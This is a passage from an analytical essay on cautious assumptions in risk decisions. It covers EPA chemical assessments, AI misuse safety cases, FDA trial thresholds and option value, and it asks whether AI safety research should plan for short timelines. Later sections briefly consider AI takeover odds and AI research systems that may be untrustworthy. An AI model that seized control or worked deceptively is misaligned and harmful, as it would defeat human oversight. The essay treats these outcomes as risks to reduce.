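The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both wanted officials to see the range of uncertainty, as Nichols and Zeckhauser had. Both accepted deliberately high estimates for screening, a quick check for risks too small to need further study, because if even an exaggerated estimate is tiny, the regulator can safely set the risk aside. Both opposed reporting only the average of estimates from two incompatible theories, which Finkel had earlier compared to treating a coin toss for a loaf of bread as if it were half a loaf. The average is still the right number to act on when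 choosing between chemicals A and B, but an official who saw only the average wouldn't know that better research on B could settle the matter.

Finkel conceded that rankings are distorted when some risk estimates include more caution than others. He suggested calculating central estimates for ranking only, though he warned that rankings based on averages can also be wrong. His concession seems to matter more than he acknowledged, because an agency with a fixed budget ranks risks whenever it decides what to work on.

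### What the EPA does now

The committee recommended no principle for choosing defaults, and the EPA largely kept the ones it had. ProPublica reports that under presidents of both parties, the agency told its scientists to assume some risk even at small doses from chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA. The agency is now changing this practice. In a draft recalculation for formaldehyde, it assumes no cancer risk below a threshold.

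In April 2026 the EPA's deputy administrator revived the complaint that conservative assumptions compound. Fotouhi (2026) wrote in *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* that stacking them can produce a "safe" level far below what occurs in nature. He cited ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment. Critics had complained that the agency's value was at least 10,000 times lower than the level naturally present in the human body. The only exaggeration Fotouhi quantified was much smaller. He said two cautious choices had made the value up to five times too strict. The comparison with nature also doesn't prove much, because natural levels might do some harm. The Union of Concerned Scientists disputes the example in *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us*, pointing out that a recent draft assessment by California reached the same conclusions as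 the EPA's 2016 value.

Fotouhi's remedy differs from that of the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser. They wanted fewer policy judgments hidden in the estimate, and they blamed some misranking on different parts of the EPA using different methods. Since 1985 a central EPA programme, the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), had judged how toxic many chemicals are. Fotouhi gave that job to the offices that write the regulations, and told them to make the policy judgments involved to suit their own legal duties. He doesn't ask for probabilities or expected values in the memo. He encourages outside bodies that have relied on IRIS values to review how they used them. For state programmes, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), that means considering whether to keep standards based on those values or develop their own. The EPA's estimates may become less cautious on the whole,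 but they could also become harder to compare.

### Chains of cautious assumptions about AI

To judge whether a model is safe to release, a developer might estimate how many people will try to misuse it, how often they will succeed and how much damage each success will do, and multiply the three. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) makes this calculation for an imaginary developer. The calculation rests on six simplifying assumptions, some of them false, and the paper says all six can be made conservative. It also warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf". Nichols and Zeckhauser had the same worry about the EPA, where officials who knew the numbers were inflated might discount them by whatever amount they liked.

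Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) made this kind of calculation for cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the world's losses. They chose most of the inputs as illustrations and assumed that AI gives defenders no help.

That assumption exaggerates some dangers more than others. About $49.7 billion of the total comes from common crime such as phishing, where the authors believe defensive AI is most mature, and about $18.3 billion comes from more skilled attackers. If defenders used AI to prevent 75 percent of the extra common crime, the losses from it would fall to $12.4 billion and the total to $30.7 billion. Skilled attackers become the larger problem once defenders prevent more than about 63 percent of that crime. A developer who used the original figures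 to decide where to put its safeguards could therefore make the same mistake as the regulator who cracked down on substance B.

The same estimate works better for deciding whether to give the public access at all. The paper compares it with $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of a catastrophic risk. The law applies that figure to a single incident, while the estimate covers a year. Even if defenders prevented all the extra common crime, the remaining $18.3 billion would be far above $1 billion. A developer can clear a model if even an exaggerated estimate is low enough, but can show that a model is too dangerous only if the estimate stays high after the exaggeration is removed.

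Some of the assumptions understate the risk, as Finkel found with chemicals. Anterola and colleagues based their estimate of extra attacks on the present number of attacks, so the estimate could be far too low if AI systems attack on their own at machine speed. Their capability figures come from tests, which may miss the worst an AI model can do, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warned. A risk model of this kind also covers only the dangers its builders have thought of, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts cannot anticipate every route to extreme harm. A total that combines a few cautious assumptions with several optimistic ones and omits some dangers isn't an upper bound, even if the people who calculated it tried to be careful.

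*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what both sides wanted in 1994. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A computer then draws a value for each, combines them, and repeats this many times to produce a probability for every level of damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack but advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

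Even when expected values replace upper bounds, a risk estimate can be too low if it treats related chances as independent. Suppose an attack has two stages, and the chance of success at each is equally likely to be 10 or 50 percent. The expected value for each stage is 30 percent, and multiplying gives 9 percent. But a model that is good at one stage is probably good at the other. If the chances are always both 10 percent or both 50 percent, the chance of completing the attack is either 1 or 25 percent, which averages 13 percent. Multiplying the separate expected values would understate the danger by almost a third, and so would a simulation that drew each value independently.

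The two-chemical argument also has to be applied carefully when the worst case is a catastrophe. Nichols and Zeckhauser could largely ignore society's special fear of disasters because the cancers they discussed were few and scattered. AI developers can't ignore it, because the outcomes that worry them most would kill a great many people at once. That may be a good reason to act at a much lower probability of danger, which means lowering the action threshold without changing the risk estimate.

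## How do unequal costs of error set the direction and size of a margin?

How low a developer should set its action threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. When it is deciding whether to withhold a model, let C be the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of a missed danger. If the probability of danger is p, withholding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because it is a mistake only when the model is harmless. Releasing has an expected cost of p × L. Withholding is therefore better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

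p > C ÷ (C + L).

If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, C is 1 and L is 50, so the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. A developer who is 97 percent sure that a model is harmless should still withhold it, because the expected harm is 0.97 from withholding and 1.5 from releasing. But if many people badly need the model, C might be 10. The threshold is then 10/60, or about 17 percent, and the same developer should release the model.

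Doctors know this formula as the treatment threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's classic version as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the expression above. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*).

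The medical version also shows that L should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If a rival is about to release a similar model, withholding this one might prevent only half the damage. L then falls from 50 to 25, and the threshold rises from 2 percent to nearly 4 percent.

### Counting the same caution twice

A threshold of 1.96 percent already allows for a missed danger being 50 times as bad as a false alarm. An assessor who also inflates the probability of danger, to be safe, counts that difference twice. If she triples every probability, she reaches the threshold when the true probability is only 0.65 percent. She is then acting as if a missed danger were about 150 times as bad as a false alarm, though nobody has argued that it is.

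When the true probability of danger is 1 percent, she reports 3 percent and the developer withholds the model. Withholding has an expected cost of 0.99, compared with 0.5 for releasing. If a colleague has also tripled L to be safe, the threshold drops to 0.66 percent, and the developer will withhold any model whose true probability of danger is above 0.22 percent.

Officials run the same risk when they compare an upper-bound cancer estimate with an already strict limit. A National Academies text on risk describes a conservative estimate as protective in a single decision, "but at a price". Here, the expected cost roughly doubles.

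The remedy, which Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed for chemicals, is for the assessor to report an expected value, with any caution built into the threshold. A developer who has only the tripled figure can still use it by tripling the threshold to 5.9 percent, but only if someone recorded how much the figure was inflated.

### Choosing a number

Many decisions require a quantity instead of a yes or no. For example, a developer might expect attackers to use its new model to find flaws in a popular program, and need to decide how many repairs to have engineers ready for. The developer's best estimate is that the model can find 400 of the program's 1,000 flaws. Its uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, so there is about a two in three chance that the true number is between 300 and 500. Each repair it isn't ready for costs 50 times as much as each one it prepares for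 needlessly.

The developer can decide how many repairs to prepare for by considering one more at a time. Preparing for another repair saves L if the true number of flaws is above its present figure, and wastes C if it isn't. So it should keep adding repairs as long as the probability that the true number is higher exceeds C/(C + L), the same threshold as before. It stops at the value x where

F(x) = L ÷ (C + L),

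and F(x) is the probability that the true number is no higher than x. With costs of 1 and 50, x is the 98th percentile of the distribution, or about 606 repairs.

Now suppose the developer also uses the model to find flaws in the program before attackers do, and pays people to look for those it expects the model to miss. If it overestimates the model, nobody will look for some of the flaws the model misses, and each of those costs 50. If it underestimates the model, people will duplicate the model's work at a cost of 1 per flaw. These costs are the reverse of the earlier ones, so the developer should count on the model to find only about 194 flaws, the 2nd percentile. It still believes the model can find about 400, but it should act on 606 in the first decision and 194 in this one.

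Which figure is best depends on the penalty for error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that a percentile is best when the penalty per unit of error is fixed but differs between overestimates and underestimates. If the two penalties are equal, the best figure is the median. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the mean is best.

Gneiting simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset's value to show how much the scoring rule matters. One forecaster knew the process that generated the values and always predicted the true mean, while another always predicted 0.05. The second had a smaller average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because predicting the median minimizes this error and the median was less than half the mean. A third forecaster, who knew both the process and how the forecasts would be scored, had an average error of 0.86.

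In the developer's first decision, the margin is 206 repairs, the gap between 400 and 606. The margin depends on how unequal the costs are and how uncertain the developer is. If a missed repair were only 5 times as costly as a needless one, the margin would be 97; at 500 times as costly, it would be 288. Making the ratio a hundred times larger only about triples the margin. But halving the standard deviation halves the margin, so measuring the model better may be more useful than arguing about the exact ratio.

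Small errors in the margin also matter little. Measured in needless repairs, the expected loss is about 243 if the developer prepares for 606 repairs and 260 if it prepares for 650. A National Academies discussion of exposure standards similarly notes that when a standard is slightly off its ideal level, the change in control costs largely offsets the change in harm. Having no margin is much worse. If the developer prepares for its best estimate of 400, the expected loss is over 2,000, more than three times the loss from preparing for all 1,000 flaws.

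These figures assume that each extra missed repair does the same damage. If being 200 repairs short is more than twice as bad as being 100 short, perhaps because the engineers can no longer keep up, the developer needs a larger margin than the formula gives.

### Pricing the two errors in drug trials

The costs so far are invented. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, tried to estimate real ones for drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency can err by approving a useless drug or by rejecting an effective one. Trials usually limit the chance of a useless drug passing to 2.5 percent, whatever the disease.

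An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explains how they measured the harm from each error. They used American health statistics from 2010 and a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). The harm from rejecting an effective drug, for each patient, was the severity of the disease. They calculated severity by adding deaths to years lived with disability, weighted by how disabling the condition was, and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or had died of it. The harm from approving a useless drug was its side effects, which they put at 0.07 for every disease, based on the harm that medical treatment does in general.

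They also counted harm during the trial. Volunteers who take a useless drug suffer its side effects, and each extra volunteer delays an effective drug for everyone. They assumed that half of the drugs tested work, then looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected cost.

| Disease | Severity | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
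| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The 2019 version gives 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5 percent is therefore far too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lenient for some others. By the 2015 calculations, a conventional trial would be ideal for a disease that affects 15,000 to 25,000 Americans and has a severity of only 0.02 to 0.04.

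The threshold formula explains most of this variation. For a trial of a given size, the model implies that the FDA should approve a drug when the probability that it works exceeds the cost of approving a useless drug divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of rejecting a drug that works. This threshold is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or 9 percent, for pancreatic cancer and 0.07/(0.07 + 0.05), or 58 percent, for prostate cancer. Under the model's assumptions, about 22 percent of the pancreatic cancer drugs approved would be useless, which patients with almost no other hope might reasonably accept.

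The rates depend heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs work. If only one in ten did, the best false-positive rate for a pancreatic cancer trial of the same size would fall from 28 percent to about 9 percent. Using one figure for side effects is also crude, since some drugs are far more toxic than others. Montazerhodjat and Lo treated every useless drug as having side effects, which they described as a worst case, so their estimates of harm already include some caution. The general pattern is more convincing than any single rate because it follows from the large differences in severity.

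The FDA has moved slightly in this direction. Its January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, describes 2.5 percent as the almost universal limit in conventional trials. For Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence, it says companies might instead choose a criterion that minimises the expected loss from both kinds of error, taking into account how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist.

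### When waiting brings information

The threshold formula assumes that a decision-maker chooses once, based on what she knows at the time. If she will learn more later, she has a reason to avoid choices she can't reverse. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

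A hypothetical government is deciding whether to dam a valley. In the long run, the dam is equally likely to bring a gain of 60 or, if the valley turns out to be ecologically precious, a loss of 40, so the expected gain is 10. Building now would add 5 from early electricity. The total is then 15, so on an ordinary calculation the government should build.

But suppose that ecologists will report the valley's value in a few years. If the government waits for the report, it can choose to build only if the news is good, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 60 = 30. That is twice the expected gain from building now, even though waiting gives up the early electricity. Without the report, building later would have an expected gain of only 10. The difference of 20 is the option value, the premium worth paying to keep the choice open until the information arrives.

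Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that option value is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore new information and do what she would have done anyway. Option value can be positive even if she doesn't dislike risk, but only if she might learn something that would change her decision. If the worse outcome were a gain of 5 instead of a loss of 40, the government would build regardless of what the ecologists found, and waiting would only lose it the early electricity.

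A developer faces a similar choice when it decides how to release a model. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can't take back the copies people download. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw access later. The second option is worth making sacrifices for only if the developer keeps looking for problems and is willing to act on what it finds.

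### When the prospect of learning argues against caution

Building a dam is all or nothing, but many dangers, such as greenhouse gases, build up gradually. In such cases, expecting to learn more can be a reason to take less care now. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) tests the economic case for the precautionary principle by comparing two societies that consume a product that may be toxic, with harm that depends on the total consumed. Both face the same risk, but in one, scientists will learn more about the toxicity before people decide how much to consume later.

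That society has a reason to consume more now, because it will adapt to the news and can expect to be better off. It also has a reason to consume less, because adapting makes its future consumption harder to predict, and people often make sacrifices now to protect themselves against an uncertain future.

Which reason is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Gollier and colleagues found that better information justifies more caution now only if people's prudence, which measures how strongly they save against future uncertainty, is more than twice their risk aversion. In the most common mathematical model of preferences, this requires relative risk aversion to be below 1, the level at which people value every doubling of their consumption equally. Published estimates range from 0.1 to 100, so we can't assume that the condition holds.

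In one set of simulations, with risk aversion at 0.5, better information cut early consumption from 10 units to 4. Consumption fell below 2 when the simulations added irreversibility, meaning that the toxic stock could not be removed faster than it decays. With risk aversion at 2 and no irreversibility, better information raised early consumption. With irreversibility added, consumption fell at some levels of information and rose at others.

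Economists still disagree about how often Arrow and Fisher's conclusion holds for such problems. Gollier and colleagues cite work by Ulph and Ulph in which it fails even in a textbook model of global warming. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) argues that the conclusion holds more widely than most researchers had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. In the standard model, such people are also highly risk-averse, so the two papers agree on when the conclusion fails.

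A product may be risky enough to restrict on present evidence, before the research is finished. The dispute is about whether the prospect of better evidence is itself a reason to restrict it further.

### When both mistakes are permanent

A precaution can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of single-use equipment, such as a fishing fleet, because nobody can recover the money spent on it by converting it to another use. When neither the damage nor the precaution can be undone, there is option value both in acting early and in waiting. Pommeret and Prieur, in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, describe the two as opposing effects.

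Pindyck (2001) gives a numerical example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. A policy to end a type of pollution would cost an unrecoverable $2 billion. The pollution does $20 of damage per ton each year. In ten years, everyone will learn whether the future figure is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. The policy would prevent damage with a present value of $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting it immediately.

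Pindyck compared that with waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the damage turns out to be $30. Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs, because the government spends the money later and perhaps never, but it adds $1.243 billion in expected damage. So waiting is better by $87 million, although the policy passes the ordinary test.

This result depends on the assumption that 2 percent of the accumulated pollution disappears each year. If only 1 percent does, the damage is harder to reverse, waiting adds $1.492 billion in damage, and the government should act at once instead of waiting.

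Greater uncertainty about the damage favours waiting in this model. With the decay rate back at 2 percent, suppose that the future damage will be either $0 or $40 per ton. Waiting is now better by $506 million instead of $87 million. The government will adopt the policy anyway if the news is bad, so waiting helps only by avoiding a wasted $2 billion if the news is good. A worse worst case is therefore not a reason to act immediately unless it also raises the expected damage. In Pindyck's example it doesn't, because the better outcome improves by the same amount.

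### When people cannot agree on the inputs

A decision-maker can use the threshold without knowing the exact probability of danger, as long as she knows whether that probability is above or below it. If experts' estimates run from 5 to 30 percent and the threshold is 2 percent, she should act. If they run from 0.5 to 10 percent, she can't use the formula to decide unless she is willing to weight the estimates and calculate an expected probability.

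Some decision theorists prefer rules that need no probabilities. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice for the true situation. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) uses maximum regret to judge ways of choosing between monitoring patients and treating them aggressively when doctors can only estimate how likely the illness is.

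These two rules and expected value can each favour a different option. In the invented example below, a developer can release a model to everyone, restrict it to approved users, or withhold it. Withholding it causes a loss of 40 whether or not the model is dangerous, because people go without its benefits.

| Option | Cost if harmless | Cost if dangerous | Worst cost | Largest regret | Expected cost at 5% danger |
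|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 | 100 | 60 | **5** |
| Restrict | 10 | 50 | 50 | **10** | 12 |
| Withhold | 40 | 40 | **40** | 40 | 40 |

Maximin favours withholding, minimax regret favours restricting, and expected value favours release. Expected value would favour restricting if the probability of danger were between 17 and 75 percent, and withholding if it were higher.

Maximin is the most cautious of the three about the worst outcome, but it ignores everything else. If withholding meant a loss of 49 instead of 40, a developer following maximin would still withhold. The developer would be accepting a loss 39 larger if the model was harmless to make the loss 1 smaller if it was dangerous.

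Minimax regret is more balanced, but its recommendation can change when someone adds an option that nobody chooses. Suppose an engineer proposes a redesign that would cost 45 if the original model was harmless and nothing if it was dangerous. The largest regret from restricting the model rises to 50, because the developer could have chosen the redesign, while the largest regret from withholding stays at 40. The rule now recommends withholding, although the costs of restricting and withholding have not changed. Expected value avoids both problems, but it requires a probability that the developer can defend. When the estimates are very rough, it seems sensible to check whether the other rules give the same recommendation, and to re-examine the assumptions if they don't.

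Disagreements about costs can matter as much as disagreements about probabilities. Two people who both put the danger at 5 percent can reach opposite conclusions if one thinks a false alarm costs 1 and the other thinks it costs 10. The formula gives little practical guidance when L is extreme. If a missed danger is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about one in a million. Almost any frightening scenario will pass it, and no one can estimate probabilities that small for a new technology.

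Adding C and L also treats all costs as if they fell on one person. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that someone dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about a drug's side effects than a company that could be sued over them. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for such differences by letting each patient weight the harms of treatment. In their version of the formula, a patient who minds those harms three times as much has a threshold three times as high.

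That works when the patient bears both the harms and the benefits. An AI developer usually doesn't. It might lose 10 by withholding a harmless model, but bear only 5 of the damage from releasing a dangerous one. Its threshold is 10/15, or 67 percent. If the public would lose only 1 from the delay but 50 from the damage, the public's threshold is about 2 percent. At a 30 percent chance of danger, the developer could assess its own losses honestly, release the model, and expose everyone else to fifteen times the risk they should accept.

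## Should research be planned as if powerful AI will come soon?

A researcher who prepares for transformative AI in 2028 will have spent a couple of years on the less useful problems if it arrives in 2040, with twelve years left for the others. Preparing for 2040 is riskier, because the researcher will have nothing finished if AI arrives in 2028. Between these two errors, assuming early arrival is the conservative choice. But some valuable work takes five or ten years, and a researcher who always assumes that AI is two years away will never begin it.

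### Why early arrival might deserve extra weight

Suppose a field of 100 researchers thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 10, and the two dates call for different preparations. If the researchers split evenly, the early date gets 250 researcher-years of work in the first five years. If AI hasn't arrived by then, all 100 turn to the later date, which ends up with 750. To give both dates equal effort, the field would have to spend its first five years entirely on the early one. The field will probably also grow, which would give the later date an even larger share of the work. This reasoning fails only for work that nobody can speed up, such as building trust between governments.

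Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, reached a similar conclusion in a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*. He agreed that the date is very uncertain, but thought most people, or at least most of the talent, should focus on early arrival. He put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development at about 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. He said that deferring more to other experts would make his median slightly later, but would also raise his probability of very early arrival.

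Greenblatt also thought that research effort does more good if powerful AI comes early, partly because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. Researchers can also aim their work better because less will change before powerful AI arrives, and they may think more clearly about a near and concrete problem than a distant one. He believed early arrival was more dangerous too, which leaves more risk to remove. He expected most work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI came late, and less of the work aimed at late arrival to be useful if it came early.

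He gave little evidence for that last claim, but examples are easy to find. A method for monitoring today's AI agents may still help in 2040, whereas a programme that introduces schoolchildren to AI safety will have produced no researchers by 2028. But much of the work on monitoring language models could become useless if a new kind of AI replaces them.

Greater danger gives research more leverage only up to a point. Suppose a research programme would double the odds of survival. If catastrophe is 5 percent likely, the programme raises the chance of survival from 95 to 97.4 percent. If catastrophe is 50 percent likely, the chance rises from 50 to 67 percent. But if catastrophe is 95 percent likely, the gain is small again, from 5 to 9.5 percent. Someone who thinks powerful AI would almost certainly cause disaster if it came soon therefore has a reason to focus on scenarios where it comes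 later, in which the same effort might raise the chance of survival more.

One reader challenged Greenblatt's view that preparing for powerful AI to come early does little harm if it comes late. The reader said AI companies argue that powerful AI could come soon, so they should lead its development to make it safe, and then they speed that development up. This objection applies more to people who build stronger models than to most safety researchers. But some safety work also makes models more useful, so anyone doing it because they expect powerful AI soon may be making it come sooner.

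### Hedging and betting

Ord makes a milder recommendation, urging governments to hedge by preparing for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify. He suspects that people already working on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date, though he admits that it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

Ord is less optimistic than Greenblatt about how well today's work will transfer. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, nobody can now predict who will be president of the United States. By then, a financial crash may have removed today's leading AI companies, and American export controls may have pushed China into building a better chip industry than it would otherwise have had. The technology may also have changed, since there were no large language models nine years before Ord wrote.

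Ord also points to what slow projects can achieve. In 2009 he helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He reckons that this did thousands of times as much good as donating alone. Ord chose this example with hindsight, and most new organisations do not grow like that, but it shows how much a portfolio could lose by excluding every project that needs a decade.

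Ord's most useful example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and influence people. He sees about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time. If a book that comes too late is worth nothing, the project keeps about 80 percent of the expected value it would have had with no deadline. Ord used to think there was no time for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time once they account for when AI might arrive.

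Whether to write the book also depends on what else the author could do. Say the alternative is a quick project that pays off before either date. Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives before the book matters. The quick project does *k* units of good if AI comes early and *t* units if it comes late, while the book does nothing in the first case and *B* units in the second. The quick project's expected value is *pk* + (1 − *p*)*t*, and the book's is (1 − *p*)*B*. The book is therefore the better choice if

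*B* > *t* + *k* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

This formula includes each part of Greenblatt's case: powerful AI will probably arrive early (*p*), effort has more leverage if it does (*k*), and the work transfers (*t*). The table gives the smallest *B* that justifies the book when the quick project transfers fully (*t* = 1).

| Chance that AI arrives first | Equal leverage in both worlds | Three times the leverage in early worlds |
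|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 13 |

At Ord's 20 percent, the book doesn't need to be twice as good as the quick project to be the better choice, even if early worlds have three times the leverage. Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so many slow projects would meet this standard. At Greenblatt's 50 percent, with the same leverage, the book has to be four times as good. The two forecasts are not quite comparable, because AI could automate its own research some time before it transforms civilisation.

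If the quick project kept only half its value in a world where powerful AI arrives late, every figure in the table would fall by 0.5. That drop is large relative to 1.25 but small relative to 13, so the dispute about transfer matters mainly to people who think early arrival is unlikely.

### What kind of future the work saves

The value of *k* is harder to estimate than it looks. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note with estimates by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, separates it into two parts. For work that makes an AI takeover less likely, leverage is the reduction in the probability of takeover multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Cutting the risk by one percentage point therefore does less good if the people it saves will probably live under a dictatorship.

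Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely have done it, capabilities will rise quickly, and governments will have made few preparations. If it happens in 2035, the world will have lived with AI at the early 2026 level or better for nearly a decade, progress after automation will probably be slower, and China may be ahead. If it happens in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and people may be able to employ human-level AI workers for some time before anything much stronger exists.

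Taylor and MacAskill assume that most of the value lies in reaching a nearly ideal future, and they estimate the chance of clearing each of four obstacles to it. Each figure below is conditional on no AI takeover and on humanity having cleared the obstacles listed above it. Taylor's estimate comes first and MacAskill's second.

| Obstacle cleared | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
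| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can strike bargains with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| All four | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.042 |

By these estimates, the future is worth 29 percent more if powerful AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027 according to Taylor, and 54 percent more according to MacAskill. The note rounds this to 30 to 50 percent. If someone could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario, early arrival would therefore offer them more leverage only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. The estimates also favor 2035 over 2045. The note gives Taylor's total for 2045 as 0.14, but her four figures multiply to 0.157,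 which reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93 percent to 75 percent.

This break-even leaves out how likely each date is. A researcher who thinks 2035 is twice as probable as 2027 has to double the break-even. On Taylor's figures, she should then concentrate on 2027 only if she could cut the risk 2.6 times as much for 2027 as for 2035.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well pass the test and should focus on the early date. If powerful AI comes that soon, skilled people will be scarce and each one can make a large difference. Funders are in the opposite position, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two when new organisations take time to build and new researchers take time to train. Later dates give funders more time to spend gradually, and perhaps a chance to pay for large numbers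 of AI researchers. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has also historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and eight years of that growth would multiply its money and people by between two and six. By then, though, governments may be spending so much that extra money does less.

The answer is different again for people who want to improve the future in other ways, for example by preventing coups that use AI. Their work matters only if there is no AI takeover, which is more likely, according to the note, if powerful AI arrives later. Its tentative advice for such people is to plan for powerful AI arriving around 2045. Greenblatt found this the most sympathetic argument against his own position, though he doubted that so much effort should go into this kind of work.

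The inputs are very uncertain. Taylor calls most of her own figures "illegible guesses". She and MacAskill differ more than threefold on whether people with good enough values will hold power in 2027, and nearly fivefold on the value of that future as a whole. The note attributes the lower value of early arrival mainly to extreme concentration of power, but that row accounts for only 5 to 8 percent of the difference between 2027 and 2035. Most of the difference comes from the two rows about values and reflection, which are the hardest to check. Taylor and MacAskill had expected later dates to look even better, until they considered how much more influence China might have. They say that with a slightly different model, or on another day, they could easily have ranked the early date first.

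A difference of 30 to 50 percent is also small compared with the disagreement about probabilities, which can change the answer severalfold. The formula is more useful than the numbers because it requires anyone who says that early worlds have more leverage to explain what they expect to happen after the danger has passed.

### Leaving unfinished work to AI researchers

Ord assumed that a book is worthless if AI arrives first, but unfinished research may still be useful. Nesov (2025) argued in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that AI systems able to do research may appear before the critical moment, and that people will be able to direct them towards problems on which humans have already made some progress. A partial theory that would take human researchers decades to complete could still be useful as instructions for these systems. Without such partial theories, people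 will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The argument applies most clearly to abstract subjects such as decision theory, since work on the internals of current models may be useful soon anyway.

Readers disagreed about whether anyone would take up the work. One thought that the leaders of AI companies would decide what their AI researchers did, so research those leaders didn't respect wouldn't be pursued. Another answered that companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best, which outsiders could use. Others replied that a company whose models had become that valuable might keep them and most of its computing power for itself. This last reply looks stronger now, because Axios reported in 2026 that Anthropic had no plan to release one of its stronger models.

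A more basic objection is that the AI systems doing the research might be untrustworthy, in which case we couldn't rely on them to make AI trustworthy. Current human theories may also be wrong and could misdirect those systems' research. The argument is also convenient for people who already do long-term research and want a reason to continue.

Such research can be worth doing even if short timelines make it about ten times less useful, as one critic guessed, and even if each hour spent on it is taken from urgent work. Suppose a five-year project competes with a quick one, and work matters three times as much if AI arrives before the long project is finished. If the chance of that is 80 percent and the unfinished project is worth nothing, the finished project has to be 13 times as valuable as the quick one to match it. If the unfinished project keeps a tenth of its value, the figure falls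 to about 6. When the chance of early arrival is 20 percent, the same change only lowers the figure from 1.75 to 1.63. Nesov's argument therefore helps most when early arrival is likely, which is when long-term research seems least promising.

It does not justify carrying on exactly as before. A researcher who expects to hand over her work should state the problem clearly, record which approaches have failed, and find ways to check answers she didn't produce. As one reader suggested, she should also leave the heavy engineering until AI has made it much easier.

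### What the forecasts of late 2026 change

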